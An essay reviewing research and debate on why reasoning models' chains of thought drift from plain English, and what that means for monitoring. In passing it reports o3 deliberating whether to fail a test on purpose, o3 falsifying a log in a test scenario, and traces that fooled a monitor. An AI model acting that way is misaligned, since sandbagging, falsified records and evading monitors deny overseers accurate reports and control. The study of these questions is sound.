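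Fabien Roger, who had run a similar test on reworded Claude traces, was 90% confident that deleting the illegible text and fine-tuning any of the models in Jose's study would lower accuracy by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for traces as illegible as o3's. He had wanted to run such an experiment but never got round to it.

It would be hard to decide which words to delete, and an editor could remove useful ones by mistake. One of R1's garbled passages contained the phrase "three product calculation", and the correct answer was three. A Claude model was confused when Jose asked it to explain the passage. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), even ordinary traces give a reasonable indication of which steps mattered when the answer is wrong, but hardly any when it is right. Deleting the same number of readable words from another set of traces would show how much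 damage careless editing does.

Fine-tuning could also hide a real loss if the model learned to do the missing steps inside its layers. Learning to do so would be much harder on problems that need long chains of dependent steps, such as the rotation task. Only OpenAI has the weights, full traces and training checkpoints to run the whole experiment on o3, the model with the best-documented strange vocabulary.

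## Why some traces drift from ordinary language

Researchers saw reinforcement learning change the language of much simpler programs years before o3 wrote "disclaim disclaim". *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes two early examples. In 2018, Mordatch and Abbeel rewarded agents that had no language for reaching goals, and the agents invented a code that combined abstract symbols, somewhat as people combine words. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues trained small language models to play games in which one player must tell another which item it means, and some of the words changed meaning.

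Those agents' messages had to make sense to a partner. During training, a reasoning model's trace usually has to make sense only to the model itself, so there is even less pressure for it to stay close to ordinary language.

### Drift without a motive

Suppose a model is writing that one instruction overrides another. In 14 of its 16 attempts at a problem it writes "overrides", and in the other 2 it writes "overshadows". The choice has no effect on the answer. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, there is a 5% chance that both attempts with "overshadows" are among them. If they are, training makes "overshadows" more likely. More often, both are among the wrong attempts, and training makes the word less likely.

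These pushes cancel out on average, but their running total still drifts away from zero, just as 10,000 tosses of a fair coin typically leave heads or tails ahead by about 100. Supervised fine-tuning would correct the model whenever its examples used the word "overrides", but outcome-based reinforcement learning makes no such correction.

Word meanings can also drift during training. If the model uses "overshadow" in a slightly new way and the attempt succeeds, training reinforces that use, and later changes build on it. A word that carries part of the reasoning can't drift so far that the model can no longer interpret it, but it can drift too far for people to understand.

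This mechanism can operate without a penalty on the trace, a monitor or any reason for the model to hide its reasoning. It tends to produce text that looks strange, whereas encoded reasoning has to look normal. Developers can counteract it with a penalty for departing from the original model's text, or with the language reward and rewritten traces that DeepSeek used for R1. The dispute in 2026 was mainly about what happens when developers don't counteract it.

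### A proof that drift has no limit

Sullivan and Koller put the mechanism into mathematical form. They define language drift as the average, over prompts, of:

drift = Σ P(text) × ln(P(text) / Q(text))

P is the probability that a person would write a given trace and answer, Q is the probability that the model would, and the sum runs over all possible traces and answers. Drift is zero if P and Q are always equal. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero for something that people do write.

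Supervised fine-tuning penalizes a model for giving very low probability to texts like its examples, and Sullivan and Koller prove that this puts a finite limit on drift. Outcome-based training scores only the answer, so drift has no upper limit. The probability of every ordinary trace can shrink towards zero as long as other traces lead to the same answer.

The proof shows that training permits drift, but Sullivan and Koller are clear that it doesn't show drift will happen. The definition of drift is also broader than illegibility. A model that always gave the same readable English solution would have a very high drift score, because it would almost never write any of the other solutions a person might.

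Their last theorem, that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach, is more alarming. They suggest that developers may have to accept less readable traces to keep improving their models. But the theorem holds even if the wording of the trace never changes. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and all write the same trace. A model that writes this trace and is wrong 1% of the time has a drift of about 0.14. If it is wrong one time in a million, its drift is about 1.06. All of this drift comes from the model being more accurate than people.

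Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can produce this result, but they argue that if a model writes a human-like trace and then correctly answers a problem people can't solve, the trace must mean something other than what it says. That may be true of a trace that copies a human mistake. But a model could find a better argument and write it in plain English, as mathematicians do when they prove something new.

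Practical results are mixed on whether controlling a model's language reduces its accuracy. DeepSeek's language reward seemed to lower its coding accuracy slightly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a reward for consistency restored it without lowering accuracy.

### Drift in three small models

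The proof does not show when drift occurs, so Sullivan and Koller also ran an experiment. They expected drift when a model has to discover new behaviour. If the model can already solve the problems, training only has to make the behaviour that works more frequent, and other research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model.

One study trained three small base models on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. It ran each combination of model and training method five times. To measure readability, it showed three other models part of each trace, without the question, and had them guess the answer the trained model would give.

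| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reinforcement learning | Readability compared with fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

The last column summarises the difference across traces cut at different points, and a negative number means reinforcement learning made the traces harder to follow. The first column counts a problem as solved if the model's first or last answer was right, because the untrained models kept inventing new questions after answering. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement under the training reward came from learning to stop after it answered. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their traces became harder to follow. The gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy.

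This fits the hypothesis, but the models differ in other ways besides how new the task was to them, and it was easy for only one of the three. The comparison also favours fine-tuning, which trained the models to copy solutions that were already clear. The drift was mild too. In one example, a trained Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could equally be a reasoning error or a change in what its words meant.

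In a second test, separate reinforcement learning runs of Llama or Gemma had more trouble following one another's traces than separate fine-tuning runs did, which suggests that each run moved in its own direction. This is what undirected drift would produce. If training had been pulling the models towards one more efficient language, the runs should have become more alike, although they could still have diverged if many languages are equally efficient. A sibling model trained on the same problems might therefore not be a reliable interpreter for monitoring.

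### Three explanations for strange traces

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research argues that outcome-based training produces semantic drift unless developers act to prevent it. His best evidence is o3, whose use of words such as "watchers" changed during training that aimed only to improve its capabilities. He also cites Meta's report on a coding model, in which gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded. The increase was especially likely on agentic software tasks.

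Schoen compares o3's early traces to notes he types on his phone, in a shorthand that has evolved until probably nobody else could read it. He is not predicting an alien language. He is more optimistic than Sullivan and Koller about remedies, and thinks easy ones probably exist. But he worries that developers won't apply them carefully, or won't check whether they make a trace less honest.

nostalgebraist considers o3 an outlier. Models from the Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families write traces much closer to ordinary English. Some are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. If strange language were the normal result, some other developer should have produced it by following a simple recipe without caring much about readability. DeepSeek did roughly that with R1-Zero, whose traces nostalgebraist remembers as much more readable than o3's.

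OpenAI's models also have verbal tics in their answers, which users read and developers train heavily. One version of GPT-5.2 often announced how it would handle a tense conversation, using phrases like "I want to say this gently (but firmly)". To nostalgebraist, these tics and o3's repetitions both look like reflexes the models learned too well. On this account, a trace may turn out readable or unreadable depending on the model's starting point and messy details of training, and current models don't have to give up clear English to perform well.

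1a3orn puts more weight on the text that models learn from. V3.2's abbreviations save no tokens but resemble those in human notes, which suggests that the model is imitating such notes. Developers often train a new model on an older model's traces before reinforcement learning. If the older traces contain strange words, the new model will probably pick them up.

1a3orn suspects that OpenAI saved time by training the GPT-5 models on o3's traces, which would explain why "marinade" and "illusions" appear in both. A shared base model could also explain it. Either way, the strange words in the GPT-5 models are not independent evidence that reinforcement learning produces such words. 1a3orn expects better training to eventually remove this style from OpenAI's models, since it is less efficient than English.

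Almost all of o3's traces contain some odd language, which weakens the objection that OpenAI could have filtered out the strange traces before reusing them, since filtering might not have left a clean set. 1a3orn initially suspected that the published excerpts were about one-in-a-thousand cases, but accepted that the odd words were very common after seeing the counts. Inheritance can explain how the words spread, but not where o3 got them.

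### o3 before its safety training

Apollo Research later obtained a few more o3 traces, produced after the model's capabilities training but before its safety training. Endless repetition was far rarer in these than in the released model's traces. OpenAI's safety training included supervised fine-tuning on traces, and Schoen concluded that this fine-tuning was largely responsible for the repetition. He had previously attributed it to reinforcement learning.

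The earlier traces are still odd. In one sample that Schoen and Nitishinskaya discuss, o3 is deciding whether to fail a test on purpose. It works out that the test couldn't distinguish a cunning model from an incompetent one, then writes "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". A reader can follow the argument on either side of the phrase. Schoen warns against reading the whole trace as one coherent story, because the model explores so many possibilities that several incompatible explanations of its decision could fit.

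The comparison supports Schoen's view on vocabulary, because o3's use of words changed while OpenAI was rewarding results, before any safety examples could have taught it a new style. But the most extreme passages don't count as evidence for his view, because they came from training directly on the trace, a kind of training one might have expected to make traces clearer.

nostalgebraist drew attention to this awkward result. If pressure on a trace can make it less readable, a readable trace is doubtful evidence of pressure. Schoen replied that fine-tuning on examples differs from rewarding a trace for sounding helpful and harmless. That is a fair distinction, but it means his claim has to specify the kind of pressure. Nobody has explained why this particular fine-tuning led to repetition.

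The early o3 traces also don't show how typical o3 is. nostalgebraist finds even these less readable than any other model's traces, including R1-Zero's. OpenAI reports that reasoning about graders and oversight also increased in more recent training runs, but its published counts of changes in word use come from o3.

### Why Claude's readable traces settle little

Claude models seemed to be the best counterexample to the idea that traces drift by default, because their traces had stayed in fairly plain English. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic had said that it rewarded traces directly in earlier models but stopped with Claude 4.5. The newer models first learned from the older models' traces, then went through reinforcement learning without the direct reward, and their traces remained readable. This suggested that starting with readable traces could keep a model's reasoning readable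 through later training.

It then emerged that Anthropic had not kept traces away from its graders as well as it intended. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases:

- Graders saw the traces of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this.
- A technical error exposed traces in less than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's training samples, concentrated near the end of training.
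- Another error exposed traces in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

Redwood Research thinks that checking 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of inputs were faulty, the chance of missing all of them would be about one in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. A better test would be to alter the trace, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the reward changes. A developer could automate this on a large scale.

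Schoen took these incidents as evidence against the theory that Claude's readability came only from a good starting point. But accidentally exposing the traces to graders may not have changed their wording much, because the graders had no instructions about how to treat them. The recorded incidents also don't include Claude 4.5, the first generation that nostalgebraist's argument relied on.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that the accidents are the main cause. He still thinks training has shaped Claude's traces considerably, because the models don't sharply separate their private reasoning from their answers. They sometimes reason in the answer itself, where training rewards text that people like, and the resulting habits can carry over to the trace. The traces a model learns from before reinforcement learning may also contain examples in which an older model clearly left some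 of its reasoning unwritten.

Schoen and nostalgebraist agree that Claude models inherited their style from models whose traces Anthropic had rewarded. Schoen sees this as pressure on the trace, passed down between generations, while nostalgebraist sees it as a good starting point. Both descriptions fit, but they disagree more usefully about what would happen after much more reinforcement learning without further pressure. If wording drifts by default, an inherited style should fade. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 reason in somewhat denser language, which is weak evidence of such fading, but their traces are still mostly readable, and denser language isn't necessarily drift.

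A model's answers can drift from ordinary English while remaining readable, and heavy training to please readers evidently doesn't always prevent this. Users complain about "Claudish", the peculiar style of Claude's answers, and have made tools to translate it into plain English. One tool gives the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge.

### Whether a clean trace is a bad sign

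In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen argues that a messy trace is more reassuring than a polished one because it suggests that training has not taught the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. He cites a study in which, as models' rewards moved further from their stated values, their traces contained more self-justification and fooled a monitor more often.

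In a test of o3 that used a scenario about falsifying a log, safety training reduced the share of traces that discussed graders or oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether o3 had started to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

However, a readable trace is weaker evidence of pressure if models often write clearly without it, and the two sides dispute how often they do. Suppose half of all models have had pressure on their traces, and 95% of those models write readable traces. If only 20% of the other models do, a readable trace raises the probability of pressure from 50% to about 83%. If 80% of them do, it raises the probability to only about 54%. Schoen's inference is strong if drift is the default, so using it as evidence for that default would be circular.

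For most of the readable model families on nostalgebraist's list, outsiders still don't know enough about the training to say what kept the traces readable. Better disclosure would help. A commenter on *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains of Thought* observed in October 2025 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they trained on traces, while OpenAI said it did not. OpenAI has since found that it had accidentally graded traces.

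### Evidence from other models

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without example traces or a reward for readable language. The results partly support Schoen, but the problem DeepSeek emphasised was that the model mixed languages. Sullivan and Koller note that this may not count as drift, since bilingual people do it too. R1-Zero is therefore evidence that outcome-based training can loosen a model's style, and weaker evidence that it gives words new meanings.

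R1 has been harder to use as evidence. Schoen cited its illegible traces in Jose's study, but attributed its usual readability to DeepSeek's repairs. nostalgebraist objected that this let Schoen count R1 as support whether or not its traces were legible. In Jose's original figures, R1-Zero was only slightly less legible than R1. If those figures were right, the repairs had done little. In a comment on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose said that Schoen's claims held up fairly well even without the disputed results from Jose's study.

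Reinforcement learning can also make traces more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models with rewards for correct answers and format. They then gave the models hints and had another model read the traces to detect when a hint had influenced the answer. They scored the results by multiplying the share of influenced cases that the monitor caught by the share of uninfluenced cases that it correctly cleared.

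| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further gain from step 300 to 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Coding | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early in training, and it depended on the training data. Training on instructions helped even after 600 steps of training on other tasks. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the models' narrower range of responses and greater attention to the prompt. Better task performance did not reliably come with better monitorability.

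These results are evidence against the view that outcome-based training always makes traces less useful to a monitor. They are weaker evidence about semantic drift, because the test measures whether a trace reveals the influence of a hint, and a trace could reveal or conceal that influence whether or not its language is ordinary. Both models had also learned from long example traces before the experiment, so the results fit nostalgebraist's view that a good starting point matters. Training a small model for 800 steps may also be too little to show the kind of change that happened in o3.

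### A training run that could decide

Each explanation has trouble accounting for some of the evidence. Drift by default doesn't explain why R1-Zero ended up so much more readable than o3. Poor training quality doesn't easily explain changes that built up steadily while o3 was becoming one of the best models of its time. Schoen also objects that it requires a new technical fault for each strange model, including GPT-5.3-Codex with its scattered foreign words. Imitation of human text explains "Dg" well, but it doesn't explain the use of "Redwood" to mean almost any safety test, since people don't use the word that way.

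Larger failures of prediction would be stronger evidence against each view. Schoen's view would be refuted if words kept their usual meanings throughout a long outcome-based training run in which nobody had put pressure on the traces of the model or its predecessors. nostalgebraist's would be seriously weakened if several developers started from readable traces, trained their models well and saw meanings drift every time. 1a3orn's would be refuted if reinforcement learning regularly produced new meanings with no source in human writing or in an earlier model's traces.

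A controlled experiment could test all three. A developer would start from a base model trained only on text that predates reasoning models, since newer web pages may contain their traces. One copy would be trained with reinforcement learning alone. Others would first be trained on either plain human solutions or traces full of o3's vocabulary. All the copies would get the same problems, including some well beyond the base model's ability, with no length penalty and no grader given access to the trace. For comparison, some runs would add a reward for readable language.

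| Starting point, with rewards only for answers | Drift by default | Starting point and training quality | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Meanings drift | Varies with the details of training | Resembles human notes |
| Plain human solutions | Meanings gradually drift | Usually stays readable | Stays close to the solutions |
| o3's vocabulary | Keeps drifting | Probably stays strange | Stays strange at first, then fades if English works better |

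The run that starts from plain human solutions would be the most informative. Researchers would need to repeat it several times, since a single strange result could be an accident, and try several training settings. If meanings drifted only under settings that also produced weaker models, better training would fix the problem. Developers could not count on that if meanings also drifted in the strongest models.

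Researchers would have to save copies of the model throughout training and track what individual words referred to, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did for o3. Developers could start with the checkpoints they already have, provided they also published which graders were given the traces and which older models the examples came from.
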